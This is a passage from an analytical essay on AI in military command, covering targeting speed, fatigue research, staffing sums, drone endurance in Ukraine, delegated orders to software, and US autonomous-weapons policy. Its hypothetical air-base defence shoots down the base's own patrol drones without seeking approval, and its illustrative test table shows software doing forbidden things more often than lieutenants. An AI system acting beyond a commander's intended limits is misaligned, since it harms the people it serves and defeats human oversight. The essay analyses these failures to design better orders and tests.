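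An exercise could measure the gain directly. Two staffs of similar skill would get the same intelligence, aircraft and weapons, but only one would have Maven. Referees would count how many correct targets each staff prepared in a day and how many wrong ones it approved. The staffs would then swap, so that a difference in skill wouldn't be mistaken for an effect of the software. The exercise should begin without a ready-made target list, because both staffs might look equally fast if they had one.

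It is harder to test whether the pace wins wars. The fairest comparison would be between two campaigns with the same aims, enemy and forces that differed only in the speed of targeting, but no such pair exists. Wargames can come closer. Researchers could play the same war many times, each time giving a randomly chosen side targeting that is ten times faster, and hold the weapons stocks constant. They should judge each game by whether a side got what it went to war for, since counting targets would automatically favour the faster side. The games would also have to let the slower side fight over something else, as Iran did.

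## Fighting day and night: fatigue, shifts and machine endurance

Cancian and Park listed the crews' need for rest among the reasons American strikes on Iran settled at a few hundred targets a day. The software that helped choose those targets could run all night, which Husain and Allen count among AI's main advantages. Continuous operations (fighting day and night without a planned pause) have always depended on relieving people and replacing equipment. AI can take over some of the work, but people still have to check targets, repair aircraft and command forces, and they get tired. Machines also stop working more often than descriptions of software as tireless suggest.

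### What too little sleep does

People in a long campaign more often sleep too little for weeks than go several days without sleep. Belenky, Wesensten and colleagues studied this kind of sleep loss for the US Army in *Patterns of performance degradation and restoration during sleep restriction and subsequent recovery* (2003). They had 66 volunteers, all licensed to drive commercial vehicles, spend three, five, seven or nine hours a night in bed for seven nights, then eight hours a night for three more. Four times a day, each volunteer watched a small display for ten minutes and pressed a button whenever a timer on it started running. The researchers counted any response slower than half a second as a lapse.

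| Hours in bed | Average sleep | Performance during the week | Felt sleepier? | After three eight-hour nights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 7.9 h | Normal | No | Normal |
| 7 | 6.3 h | Slower, no more lapses | No | Still slow |
| 5 | 4.7 h | Slower, more lapses by the sixth day | No | Still slow, still more lapses |
| 3 | 2.9 h | More lapses from the third day, and rising | Yes | Better, but below normal |

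The five-hour group should worry a headquarters most, because its members missed more signals by the end of the week but did not rate themselves any sleepier. In the three-hour group, sleepiness ratings returned to normal during the recovery nights, but reaction speed did not. An officer who feels fine after a good night's sleep may therefore still be slow, and a commander cannot rely on staff to judge their own fitness to carry on.

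In a longer experiment by other researchers, 48 healthy adults either spent four, six or eight hours a night in bed for two weeks or went three nights without sleep. Those allowed four or six hours developed deficits as large as those seen after up to two nights awake, and again they were largely unaware of it. Lapses rose almost in proportion to the total time a person spent awake beyond about 15.8 hours a day. Someone who sleeps six hours a night is awake 2.2 hours longer than that each day. Over 14 days the excess adds up to about 30 hours, roughly the same as for someone who stays awake for 46 hours straight.

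Belenky and colleagues thought that the performance of people who get at least four hours' sleep a night would drop and then hold steady, but their one-week study may have been too short to tell. In *Predicting vigilance vulnerability during 1 and 2 weeks of sleep restriction*, lapses of attention among people on five hours a night increased about 2.7 times as fast in the second week as in the first. Among those on six and a half hours, they increased at nearly the same rate in both weeks. *Neurobehavioral dynamics following chronic sleep restriction* found that people who had slept four hours a night for five nights had still not fully recovered after a night with ten hours in bed. The air war against Iran lasted 38 days, longer than any of these experiments.

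A single long day also does harm. Dawson and Reid (1997), in *Fatigue, alcohol and performance impairment*, found that moderate fatigue impaired people more than alcohol at the legal limit did. Tewari, Soliz and colleagues (2011), in *Does our sleep debt affect patients’ safety?*, give the figures: after 17 hours awake, people performed as they did with 0.05 per cent alcohol in their blood, and after 24 hours as they did with 0.10 per cent. An officer who gets up at six and is still reviewing targets at eleven at night has been awake for 17 hours. A repeat of the comparison with 39 transport workers and soldiers gave a similar result, and on some tests the sleepless volunteers were up to 50 per cent slower than the drinkers.

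Most of these tests measure alertness and coordination, and a tired officer may still judge a familiar situation well. Evidence from hospitals is closer to the work of a targeting staff, because a doctor making a diagnosis, much like an analyst identifying a target, has to work out what something is from incomplete signs. Tewari and colleagues describe two studies of trainee doctors in intensive care. On a schedule that included shifts of 24 hours or more, the trainees made 36 per cent more serious errors than on one with shorter shifts, and 5.6 times as many serious diagnostic errors.

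### Tired crews at sea and at drone controls

Two American destroyers collided with merchant ships before dawn in the western Pacific in the summer of 2017. USS Fitzgerald hit a container ship off Japan at about 1:30 a.m. on 17 June, and seven sailors died. USS John S. McCain hit a tanker near Singapore at 5:24 a.m. on 21 August, and ten died. The Navy's inquiry found that Fitzgerald's leaders had let a crowded schedule tire the crew and had not assessed the risk. On the McCain, the people on watch had averaged about five hours' sleep in the previous day, according to the National Transportation Safety Board, and they became confused about which console was steering the ship.

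Investigators blamed fatigue, along with poor training, poor procedures and, on the McCain, a badly designed control system. The crews' hours were not unusual. A Navy study of one destroyer in 2014 found sailors on duty for 108 hours a week, which leaves eight and a half hours a day for sleep, meals and everything else.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, has pressed the armed forces about fatigue for years. Its report *Military Readiness* (2024) links fatigue to fatal accidents and to hundreds of millions of dollars in damage to ships, vehicles and aircraft. For more than a decade, a majority of service members have reported in Pentagon surveys that they sleep less than six hours a night, although the Pentagon recommends at least seven. GAO also surveyed 190 officers in jobs where fatigue was very likely (AUSA, *GAO Urges More Efforts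 to Combat Troops’ Fatigue*). More than a quarter slept six hours or less, and half rated their sleep poor or extremely poor (Air Force Times, *Pentagon needs to wake up on troops' lack of sleep, watchdog says*, 2024). The survey was too small and selective to show much about the whole force, but it covered the kind of people who would staff an operations centre at night.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that nobody in the Pentagon was in charge of dealing with fatigue and that the Pentagon's research on it was fragmented. GAO also reports that tired troops shoot less accurately and take more risks, which matters if the same people decide whether to approve a strike.

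Moving crews away from the fighting does not prevent fatigue. American Predator crews flew their drones over Iraq and Afghanistan from bases in the United States and slept at home. But they worked rotating shifts, and in an Air Force study in the mid-2000s nearly 40 per cent reported a moderate to high chance of falling asleep while operating an armed aircraft. Anthony Tvaryanas and Glen MacPherson surveyed drone pilots again after their unit changed its shift pattern, and reported in 2009 that fatigue was still common. The body clock makes people sleepiest between about three and seven in the morning, and night workers have to sleep in daylight after their shifts.

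### How many people one post needs

A post staffed day and night takes 168 hours of work a week. If one person can sustain 42 hours a week, the post needs four people, or five if a fifth of the staff are always on leave, ill, wounded or in training.

The earlier example of a thousand targets a day needed seven reviewers at work at any one time. The size of the team behind them depends on how hard they work:

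| Hours each person works a week | People per post | With a fifth absent | For seven posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 4 | 5 | 35 |
| 56 (eight hours every day) | 3 | 3.75 | 27 |
| 84 (twelve hours every day) | 2 | 2.5 | 18 |

A headquarters can get through a short crisis with the staffing in the bottom row, but nobody has a day off, and the twelve hours between shifts have to cover meals, washing, travel and any work that overruns. Kept up for weeks, this schedule produces the kind of restricted sleep that the laboratory volunteers had. A force that bases its staffing on a ten-day exercise may therefore have half the people it needs for a long war, and the shortage will not be obvious at first.

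Shifts also create handovers, in which one person passes on what they know to the next. A doctor on shorter hours is more alert but hands over more patients. Tewari and colleagues cite a New York study in which complications were more frequent when another doctor covered for the patient's usual one. They suggest that a tired doctor who knows the patient may do better than a rested doctor who doesn't.

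Suppose each handover passes on 95 per cent of what matters. After a day with three handovers, 86 per cent of what the first officer knew remains, and after a week with 21, about a third. A good log prevents much of this loss, and software keeps very good logs, but people still leave things out of them. A night officer may reject a lorry as a target because it keeps stopping at a school. If the log records only "not approved", the software may propose the lorry again in the morning, and a new officer will see a fresh recommendation with the same high confidence.

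Structured handovers help reduce errors. In a trial at nine North American hospitals, published in 2014, doctors who followed a fixed handover format made 23 per cent fewer medical errors. An operations centre can also relieve half its team at a time, so that someone who saw the last few hours is always there. But careful handovers require more staff, because a half-hour overlap at each of 21 weekly shift changes adds 10.5 hours a week to every post, or about a quarter of a full-time job.

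### Whether machines can go without rest

Ukraine offers the best test of machine endurance, because both armies there try to keep drones over the front at all hours. In February 2025 the Ukrainian defence ministry announced Drone Line, a project to give the infantry constant cover from the air and destroy anything the enemy moved within 10 to 15 kilometres of the front. The strategist Lawrence Freedman, in a foreword to Wright, Miklaucic and Veazie's *Human, Machine, War* (2025), writes that modern drones provide constant surveillance in this war.

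Small drones have to fly in relays to keep a place under constant surveillance, because each flight is short. Suppose a quadcopter can fly for 40 minutes and has to watch a road junction 9 kilometres from its crew. At 15 metres a second, it needs ten minutes to get there and ten to get back, which leaves 20 minutes over the junction. Keeping one drone there for a whole day therefore takes 72 flights. The table shows what happens if cold weather cuts the battery's life by 30 per cent, or if the junction is 50 per cent farther away. Its figures are based on an assumed loss of one drone in every 20 flights.

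| | Minutes over the junction per flight | Flights a day | Drones in the air on average | Drones lost a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild weather, 9 km | 20 | 72 | 2 | 3.6 |
| Cold weather, 9 km | 8 | 180 | 3.5 | 9 |
| Mild weather, 13.5 km | 10 | 144 | 4 | 7.2 |

At 18 kilometres the drone would have to turn back as soon as it arrived. If each drone in the air has its own pilot, even the easiest case requires two posts, or ten people by the staffing sum. Others have to change batteries, make repairs and bring up new drones. Software that flew the drone to the junction and back would halve the piloting, but the unit would still have as many batteries to charge and drones to replace. A Russian drone unit called Rubikon also hunts Ukrainian operators, so a pilot coming off shift may not have a safe place to sleep.

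Larger aircraft can stay up far longer. An American Reaper can fly for more than a day, and Airbus's solar-powered Zephyr stayed up for 64 days in 2022. These aircraft also need people to keep them flying. In 2011 the US Air Force said it took 168 people to keep a single Predator, the Reaper's smaller predecessor, in the air for 24 hours.

Weather and jamming also interrupt drone coverage. Thermal cameras let drones work at night, but fog blinds most of them, and in November 2025 Russian troops used dense fog to push into the town of Pokrovsk. Jamming can cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot. Both sides now fly some drones on long optical fibres, which are immune to jamming but add weight and can snag. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI reported in February 2025 that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's small explosive drones failed to reach their targets. At that rate, a unit needs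 between two and a half and five drones for every hit, and a late delivery will halt its strikes. American missile stocks limited the war against Iran in the same way.

Software on a server comes closest to a machine that never tires. It can run for months and process the thousandth image of a night the same way as the first. But it needs electricity, computing capacity and a connection to the people who use it. On 24 July 2025 a software fault cut off the Starlink satellite network worldwide for about two and a half hours, and Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, said it was down along the entire front. Computing capacity can also run short when staffs want it most. The Pentagon's use of language models jumped during the Iran war, and a headquarters that shares its computers with other users may have to wait.

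Copies of a program can all fail together, as they did after the faulty CrowdStrike update. A model can also get worse without stopping. If the enemy changes its camouflage, the model will recognise fewer vehicles while running at the same speed, perhaps with the same confidence scores. Somebody therefore has to test its performance from outside, as with the volunteers who did not notice their own lapses.

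Machines can greatly extend a force's endurance, especially in computing and long-range surveillance. That endurance then depends much less on sleep and more on supply. General James Rainey, in another foreword to the same book, says the American army aims to move risk and work onto machines so that people can concentrate on judgement and command. That can reduce the number of pilots or analysts, but in Ukraine the units that fly the most drones still need large support crews.

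### Drugs, sensors and brain links

Armed forces have also used drugs to keep people working longer. The US Air Force has given dextroamphetamine and modafinil to aircrew on long missions, and *Minds at War* (Kania, 2020) reports that the PLA was interested in modafinil too. Such drugs can keep a sleepless person alert for several hours, which helps a pilot who has to land after a long flight. They do not replace the missed sleep, and they may not restore people's ability to judge their own performance. In 1997 the Canadian defence researchers Joseph Baranski and Ross Pigeau reported that modafinil helped volunteers perform better during 64 hours of work without sleep, but also made them overconfident about their performance.

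Accidents are harder to interpret. In April 2002 two American F-16 pilots over Afghanistan had taken dextroamphetamine when one of them bombed Canadian troops who were on a training exercise, killing four. The pilots' lawyers blamed the drug and the Air Force rejected the claim, but there is no way to test whether the bombing would have happened without it.

Tired people misjudge how impaired they are, and wearable sensors could help. A ring or watch can record roughly how long each officer slept, which gives a commander better evidence than the officer's word. But hours of sleep are only a rough guide to performance, because people cope differently with lost sleep. In their experiment, Belenky and colleagues also timed how quickly volunteers fell asleep in a dark room, and this separated the groups less reliably than the reaction test did. They concluded that employers should judge fitness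 for duty by measuring performance. A reaction test at the start of each shift would take only a few minutes, though a unit would first have to establish what score is too low. It would also need a replacement for any officer who failed, which a staff with 2.5 people per post does not have.

The most ambitious idea is to connect the brain directly to a computer. In 2015 a team from Tsinghua University in Beijing and its partners used electrodes on the scalp to let people spell out text at up to 5.3 bits a second. In 2024 Neuralink's first patient, who is paralysed, moved a cursor with a brain implant at 8 bits a second, while the company's engineers scored about 10 with an ordinary mouse. This is a big advance for paralysed people, but an officer with working hands would gain nothing from it yet. He or she may gain little later either, because Zheng and Meister estimate that human thought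 also runs at 10 bits a second.

A faster brain link could transmit a commander's brain activity in detail without helping the commander decide sooner. Paradromics, an American company, said in 2025 that its implant had carried more than 200 bits a second from the brains of sheep. The researchers played tones to the sheep and read the sounds back from the part of the brain that handles hearing, so the test involved no decisions. For a pilot avoiding another aircraft, a perfect brain link would save only the 0.4 seconds spent moving the controls.

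PLA researchers have been more hopeful than these numbers justify. Kania quotes Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who ran the Chinese military's science and technology commission, as saying that "human-machine hybrid intelligence will be the highest form of future intelligence". A team at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology had worked on brain-machine interfaces for more than 20 years and could use brain signals to operate a robot or drive a vehicle. Military medical researchers put implants in macaques, and Tianjin University helped develop a chip for decoding brain signals. Scholars at the defence university proposed linking brains in a network to form a "combat brain" that would improve commanders' understanding of the battlefield.

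The demonstrations Kania describes are of controlling machines by thought, and driving a vehicle that way is still much harder than using a steering wheel. Wu Haitao, one of the military medical researchers, admitted that brain networking was "far from mature", though he expected it to surpass existing technology eventually. China has invested more since then. In July 2025 seven government departments published a plan for a brain-interface industry, with targets for 2027 and 2030, but its main uses are medical and industrial. Officers can already send one another far more by radio than any of them has time to absorb, and a network of brains would have to solve that problem too.

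Better displays are a more promising use of the same effort. If software can show an officer the one fact that makes a target doubtful, the officer spends fewer seconds trying to understand the situation.

### The commander's night

On the morning of the McCain collision, the captain had been on the bridge since 1:15 a.m. because the ship was entering one of the world's busiest straits. Shortly before the crash, he saw a helmsman struggling and ordered the crew to split steering and engine control between two people. The order was sensible, but it set off the confusion that led to the collision. Fitzgerald's captain was asleep in his cabin when his ship collided. The officer in charge of the bridge had not called him when another ship came too close, as his standing orders required.

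Commanders whose software works all night may have to choose between broken sleep and no sleep. Suppose the software sends twelve questions a day that only the commander may answer, spread evenly over 24 hours. Four of them will arrive during an eight-hour sleep. Answering all four would interrupt the commander's sleep every night, and the commander would often be groggy when answering, since grogginess can last up to half an hour after a sudden waking. A commander who stays up instead will have been awake for 17 hours by late evening, and by the next morning will be as impaired as a drunk driver.

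A deputy with full authority can command at night. This works well if the commander and deputy think alike and hand over carefully. If they don't, subordinates will soon learn which of them is more likely to approve a strike and save their requests for that shift.

Commanders also have to visit their units, both to be seen and to find out how tired the troops are, whether a subordinate's confident report is true, and whether people still believe in the plan. They cannot easily do this if they have to stay near a secure screen in case the software sends a question, and a map that updates every few seconds makes it tempting to skip the visits. Cutting the twelve daily questions to three would leave only one during the night and allow time for a visit by day. The commander would have to decide beforehand who or what may answer the other nine, and within what limits.

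## Giving orders in advance: staffs, delegation and one person directing many machines

A commander who wants to sleep through the night has to make some of that night's decisions the day before. All sides in this debate expect people to make more decisions in advance, through orders, limits and settings, and fewer at the moment of action. Even in a centaur team, where an officer approves each strike, somebody has already decided which targets the officer will see.

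American doctrine has started to allow for this. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved new principles for choosing targets, which it has not released but Bloomberg has read. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries Bloomberg's report, quotes a chapter on the future that describes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements can be true, because the chapter describes future systems and the official was describing today's. But if a person only monitors, whoever writes the order has to make in advance most of the judgements that the person used to make on the spot.

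### What an order to software has to contain

Imagine an air base that expects small drones to attack during the night. It has jammers, guns and a limited stock of interceptors, and its commander wants software to run the defence. The order needs at least seven parts:

| Part | Question it answers | Order for the air base |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What is the defence for? | Protect the base's people and aircraft without harming the nearby town |
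| Permitted targets | What may the system attack? | Small uncrewed aircraft that approach the base without a friendly identification signal; never people or crewed aircraft |
| Area | Where may it attack? | Within 3 km of the fence, but not over the town |
| Duration | When does its authority end? | At 6 a.m., or sooner if an officer says so |
| Force limits | What may it use, and how much? | Jam first, then fire; no more than 20 interceptors |
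| Conditions for asking | When must a person decide? | When a contact only partly fits the description, or a crewed aircraft is nearby |
| Lost link | What if nobody can answer? | Keep defending the last kilometre for ten minutes, then stop firing and only track |

Most existing automatic defences can't use the purpose, so the other six parts have to compensate. The rule for a lost link is the hardest to write. If the system stops firing whenever it loses contact, the enemy can stop it by jamming the link, but if it carries on indefinitely, it may still be firing after the commander has changed the plan. The choice of ten minutes is a guess about which would be worse.

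Now twelve drones arrive together at 50 metres a second. They cross the last 3 kilometres in 60 seconds, enough time for an officer who needs ten seconds per drone to judge six. Under the order, the software deals with the ten that fit the description and refers two to the officer, one because it is unusually large and one because it is flying along the edge of the town. The officer judges those two in 20 seconds. The commander made the decision about the other ten that afternoon, when giving the order, without having seen them.

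Commanders are under pressure to delegate in this way. In a September 2026 memorandum, Hegseth tells them to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a counter-drone weapon. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* notes that the memorandum mainly speeds up approval of new equipment and leaves the rules on using it unchanged.

### A case the author did not foresee

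At two in the morning, four of the base's own patrol drones are out looking for intruders when the attack begins. The system jams first, as ordered. The jamming cuts the patrol drones' radio links and blocks the signals that identify them as friendly. Their manufacturer programmed them to fly home if they lose contact, so they head for the base. The radar now shows four small uncrewed aircraft approaching without identification, inside the permitted area and hours. They fit the description, so the system shoots them down without requesting human approval.

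Both instructions, to jam before firing and for a lost drone to fly home, made sense, but combining them caused the mistake. Perrow thought people on the spot were needed to handle this kind of unexpected interaction. A sergeant at the gun might have noticed that the four contacts came from the patrol area, evenly spaced, a few seconds after the jamming started.

The commander could add an exception for aircraft on the patrols' return route, but an enemy who had watched the base for a few nights could then fly in along that route. A safer rule would make the system refer a contact to an officer if it first appears after jamming starts and comes from an area where friendly drones are flying. But that would take up officers' time during an attack and fix only this one problem.

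A similar gap can open when the target changes after the commander approves it. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a particular formation of enemy tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether the swarm may hunt for them one by one, or who would answer for it if it hit something else. At 30 kilometres an hour, a tank can travel 10 kilometres in 20 minutes, so the tanks could be anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometres. The commander approved an attack on one group of vehicles in one place, and searching that whole area is a different decision.

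### Mission command with people and with machines

Armies have long had to give orders for situations they could not foresee. Mission command, which leaves the method to subordinates, goes back about 150 years to the Prussian army, and NATO has adopted it as its command philosophy. In Australian doctrine, which Hepworth and colleagues quote, command has five elements: a commander has responsibility, authority and accountability, and uses them to make decisions and to lead. Software can make decisions, and a commander can delegate some authority to it, but nobody can hold it accountable.

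A human subordinate also protects a commander from flawed orders. If a clerk swaps two digits in a map reference, so that a battery is ordered to shell its own headquarters, the lieutenant will call back before firing. If the order is to destroy a fuel depot so that enemy tanks can't refuel, but the tanks have already refuelled and left, the lieutenant will look for another way to stop them or ask whether the strike is still worth making. Soldiers must also refuse a plainly unlawful order, and a court can punish them for obeying it.

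The software that steers a small attack drone can do neither of these things. It compares the camera image with a stored pattern and has no information about why anyone wants the target hit. Engineers can add checks, such as rejecting any map reference behind friendly lines, but these catch only the mistakes that someone anticipated.

In 2024 the US Army researchers Vinicius Goecks and Nicholas Waytowich described COA-GPT, a system that uses a language model to turn a mission and the commander's intent into plans within seconds. They tested it on a military scenario in a modified version of StarCraft II. The work shows that a model can plan from a stated purpose, but it is much weaker evidence that a model would infer a purpose that nobody stated.

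Asking for help seems to be harder for AI models. In a 2025 study of ambiguous programming tasks, Sanidhya Vijayvargiya and colleagues removed details from the instructions. The models struggled to tell which instructions were incomplete, though they did much better on those tasks when they asked the user questions. Newer models may be better at this. But a programmer is usually there to answer questions and can rerun a program that goes wrong, which a commander may not be able to do.

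A machine can also query an order only while it has a communications link, and the military case for autonomy is strongest where jamming cuts that link. A lieutenant who is cut off has to decide alone too, but has spent years learning how the commander thinks. A force could give the model past orders, debriefings and the commander's answers to earlier questions. This might help the model guess well in familiar situations, but could also make it more confident in its guesses about unfamiliar ones.

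### Letting authority rise and fall

Instead of writing down every exception, a force could let software have more authority when things go well and less when they become confused. Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, built a simulation of this. Its example is a team of one person and one AI program planning a cyberattack on air defences in a coastal city, where the attack might also cut off hospitals. The AI's authority changes at this rate:

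change in authority = 0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared awareness − 0.25 × uncertainty

Shared awareness is how closely the person and the AI agree about the situation. At the start, trust is 0.40, shared awareness 0.25 and uncertainty 0.35, so the AI's authority rises at a rate of 0.18 (0.18 + 0.0875 − 0.0875). In the simulation it rose for about half an hour. Then trust collapsed faster than the oversight rules could reduce the AI's autonomy, and its authority fell abruptly.

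Maathuis and Cools intended authority to fall whenever uncertainty jumps, but their equation can't produce that result at the starting values if uncertainty runs from 0 to 1, as the other quantities appear to. Even with uncertainty at 1, the rate is 0.0175, so authority still rises slightly. Authority can fall only after trust or shared awareness has dropped, or if another part of the model takes effect because the person is overloaded. The example shows that a commander can approve a sensible rule in words and receive settings that do something else, and that a few lines of arithmetic can reveal the difference beforehand. No people took part in the simulation, so it doesn't show how real teams behave.

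### Smaller staffs

The best-known evidence that software can shrink a headquarters comes from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which has used Maven in its Scarlet Dragon exercises. In 2024 Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported that about 20 people in the corps could match the targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000. The corps wanted to make 1,000 decisions an hour on whether to strike or dismiss a target. If all 20 people made these decisions, each would have 72 seconds per target.

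The comparison is between an exercise and a war, and the 20 don't include the people who maintain the software or run the sensors. If the 20 were one shift, keeping their posts filled day and night would take about 100 people, at the five per post worked out earlier. A cut from 2,000 to 100 would still be very large, and even half that saving would change what a headquarters looks like.

In 2025 the US Air Force compared people with software more directly, in experiments where both planned responses to the same air-battle problems. Major General Robert Claude said that in one experiment people took about 16 minutes to produce three courses of action, while software produced ten in about eight seconds. The software was about 400 times as fast per plan, but some of its plans would not have worked, for example because they relied on a sensor unsuited to the weather.

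The software did better in a later experiment that year. The Air Force reported that people took about 19 minutes and that 48 per cent of their options were workable. The software was up to 90 per cent faster, which would cut the time to about two minutes, and 97 per cent of the best program's options were workable. This comparison favours the software because it sets the best program against people in general. It also doesn't show how either would do against an enemy trying to mislead them.

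The time saved also depends on how carefully an officer reads the plans. Checking ten plans for two minutes each takes 20 minutes, longer than the people in the first experiment took to write three.

Some reformers want to redesign the staff as well as give it new tools. Most Western headquarters still have separate sections for personnel, intelligence, operations, logistics and so on, an arrangement that dates from the nineteenth century. In a 2025 paper for CSIS, Benjamin Jensen and Matthew Strohmeyer compared three designs for staffs that use AI agents. They favoured an "adaptive" staff, in which small teams of people and software keep revising the plan together instead of passing documents from one section to the next. A smaller headquarters is also harder for an enemy to find, because it sends fewer signals and uses fewer tents.

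But commanders need people who can find faults in delegated orders. Someone in the drone unit would have known that the patrol drones fly home when they lose contact, and a communications officer that the jammers block the drones' identification signals. A large staff might have brought those two people into the same meeting. A staff of 20 could miss the problem unless it sends draft orders to people outside the headquarters or tests them in a simulation that includes its own side's equipment.

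The American forces are also creating new jobs for this kind of war. The Pentagon wants an Autonomous Warfare Command to reach initial capability by October 2027. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the services were to receive directions on careers in robotics by 4 December 2026. Writing and testing orders for machines could become one of those careers. The command still needs authority from Congress. A Senate defence bill contains a similar proposal, but according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), the House and Senate had not agreed on a final bill by mid-November.

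### How many machines one person can direct

Robotics researchers estimate how many machines one operator can handle with a measure they call fan-out:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a machine can work well without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator spends on it each time it needs attention. If a drone can work for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention, one person can run ten. Better software that extended the nine minutes to 99 would let the same person run 100.

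People can't work at full capacity for long. In 2007 Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain reported an experiment in which naval personnel supervised simulated Tomahawk cruise missiles and redirected them in flight. They coped with as many as 12 missiles but did significantly worse with 16. Their performance also dropped when they were busy more than about 70 per cent of the time.

DARPA's OFFSET programme ran the largest American field trials, testing swarms in mock towns. In the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, one team let a single commander direct up to 110 drones, 30 ground vehicles and 50 simulated vehicles. The commander chose a "play", such as surveying a building, and the software picked suitable robots and planned their routes. Julie Adams of Oregon State University and her colleagues estimated the commander's workload from body sensors. The estimate often crossed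 the overload threshold, but only for a few minutes at a time, and the commander still completed the missions.

This is good evidence that one person can direct a large group as it searches and moves around. It is weaker evidence that one person can direct strikes, because choosing a building to survey is much easier than deciding whether to attack the people inside it.

The averages also understate the operator's workload when a plan fails. Suppose each of 100 drones asks a question once every 100 minutes and each answer takes 30 seconds. If the questions arrive evenly, the operator is busy half the time. But if the enemy starts using civilian lorries, all 100 drones may run into the same problem within a minute. The operator could properly deal with only two of them in that minute, and answering all 100 one by one would take 50 minutes.

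An operator could save a great deal of time by giving all 100 drones the same answer, but a wrong answer would repeat the same mistake 100 times. A commander should therefore set the size of a swarm partly by how many requests the operator might receive at once, and partly by whether the drones can safely circle or land while they wait. A missile that is about to run out of fuel can't wait for an answer.

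### Weapons that finish an attack alone

Ukraine has made it common to let a drone finish an attack on a target its pilot has chosen. The pilot flies a small attack drone by video and marks a target on the screen. Software records what the target looks like and steers the drone to keep it in the center of the picture. If jamming or a hill cuts the radio link, the drone continues the attack by itself. Just Security describes a similar capability in the earlier American Switchblade 600, whose terminal guidance could pursue a selected target after losing its link. In Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, which hit airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025, operators chose the final target groups and the drones could continue without a signal.

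Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in 2025 that such guidance raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Watling and Reynolds's figures imply that 20 to 40 per cent of Ukraine's small explosive drones already reached their targets. From that baseline, guidance would multiply the hit rate by two to four, a smaller gain than Bondar's figures suggest, but it would still save thousands of drones.

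In these attacks, the weapon hits only seconds after the pilot chooses the target. A drone that loses its link 500 metres out and flies at 30 metres a second arrives in about 17 seconds. A vehicle moving at 30 kilometres an hour travels 140 metres in that time, and the drone follows it instead of searching for another. Nobody could call the drone off if civilians came into view or soldiers tried to surrender after the link failed, but the pilot had seen the vehicle's surroundings moments earlier.

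Russia's V2U, deployed in February 2025, may be different. Ukrainian intelligence says the drone is autonomous, and it can reportedly find, choose and attack targets without an operator. If so, nobody may have seen the target before the attack, and the drone's choice depends on the description in its software and the area where its crew released it. Both drones may look the same from the ground as they dive without a radio link, and an inspector would find it hard to tell from the wreckage which of them had chosen its own target.

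### What Directive 3000.09 allows

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon that a person can watch and stop.

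The directive requires weapons to let commanders and operators use "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it does not require a person to approve each shot. The US government has deliberately left the phrase open because the right level depends on the situation. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that the 2012 version neither banned autonomous weapons nor mentioned a "human in the loop". According to Breaking Defense, the 2023 revision added a flowchart and a working group to make reviews easier to follow, but no major new limits on development.

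Several parts of the air base's order have counterparts in the directive. A weapon should complete its attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander intended. If it can't, it should stop or get further instructions from an operator. The 2012 version also barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from choosing new targets after losing their link.

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior Pentagon officials, including the vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, before development begins and again before forces receive them. There is an easier path for some defensive weapons, which can skip this senior review if they meet four conditions:

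- a person supervises the weapon
- it attacks equipment and does not select people as targets
- it provides local defence for a base, vehicle or ship with people in it
- it is there to stop attacks that leave too little time, or involve too many weapons, for people to respond to each one

The defence of the air base would qualify for the exemption, though it would still need testing and a legal review. If the commander wanted the same software to pursue the drones' launch crews, it would need the senior review, because it would no longer be defending the base locally or attacking only equipment. The exemption therefore comes fairly close to separating automatic missile defence from weapons that hunt for people. Its weak point is supervision, because an officer has 60 seconds to notice that something is wrong during the drone attack, but only 2 seconds once the supersonic missile from the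 earlier table reaches the last nautical mile.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed in June, ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. The new version had not appeared by late September, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*. IANS also cites a Washington Post report that American and Russian diplomats had removed a requirement for people to review AI-identified targets from a draft United Nations framework on autonomous weapons. The draft still calls for human judgement and control. Just Security wants the new directive to say how precisely an operator must define a "specific target group", which would help to settle the case of the scattered tanks.

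### How to test whether intent carries over

The presidential memorandum requires military AI to be steerable, robust and controllable. It defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour toward a set of objectives, robustness as maintaining performance even outside the intended conditions, and controllability as the ability to monitor and correct a system. A system would need all three to follow its commander's intent, but a force would have to turn these definitions into tests.

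In one test, a commander could write an order, and officers who had no part in it would invent situations it does not cover, like the returning patrol drones. The commander would record what he or she wanted done in each situation before seeing any answers. Experienced lieutenants and the software would then receive the same order and situations, and referees would count how often each did what the commander wanted, asked for guidance, or did something the commander would have forbidden.

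The results might look like this for 100 situations:

| | Did what the commander wanted | Asked | Did something forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenants | 80 | 15 | 5 |
| Software | 85 | 3 | 12 |

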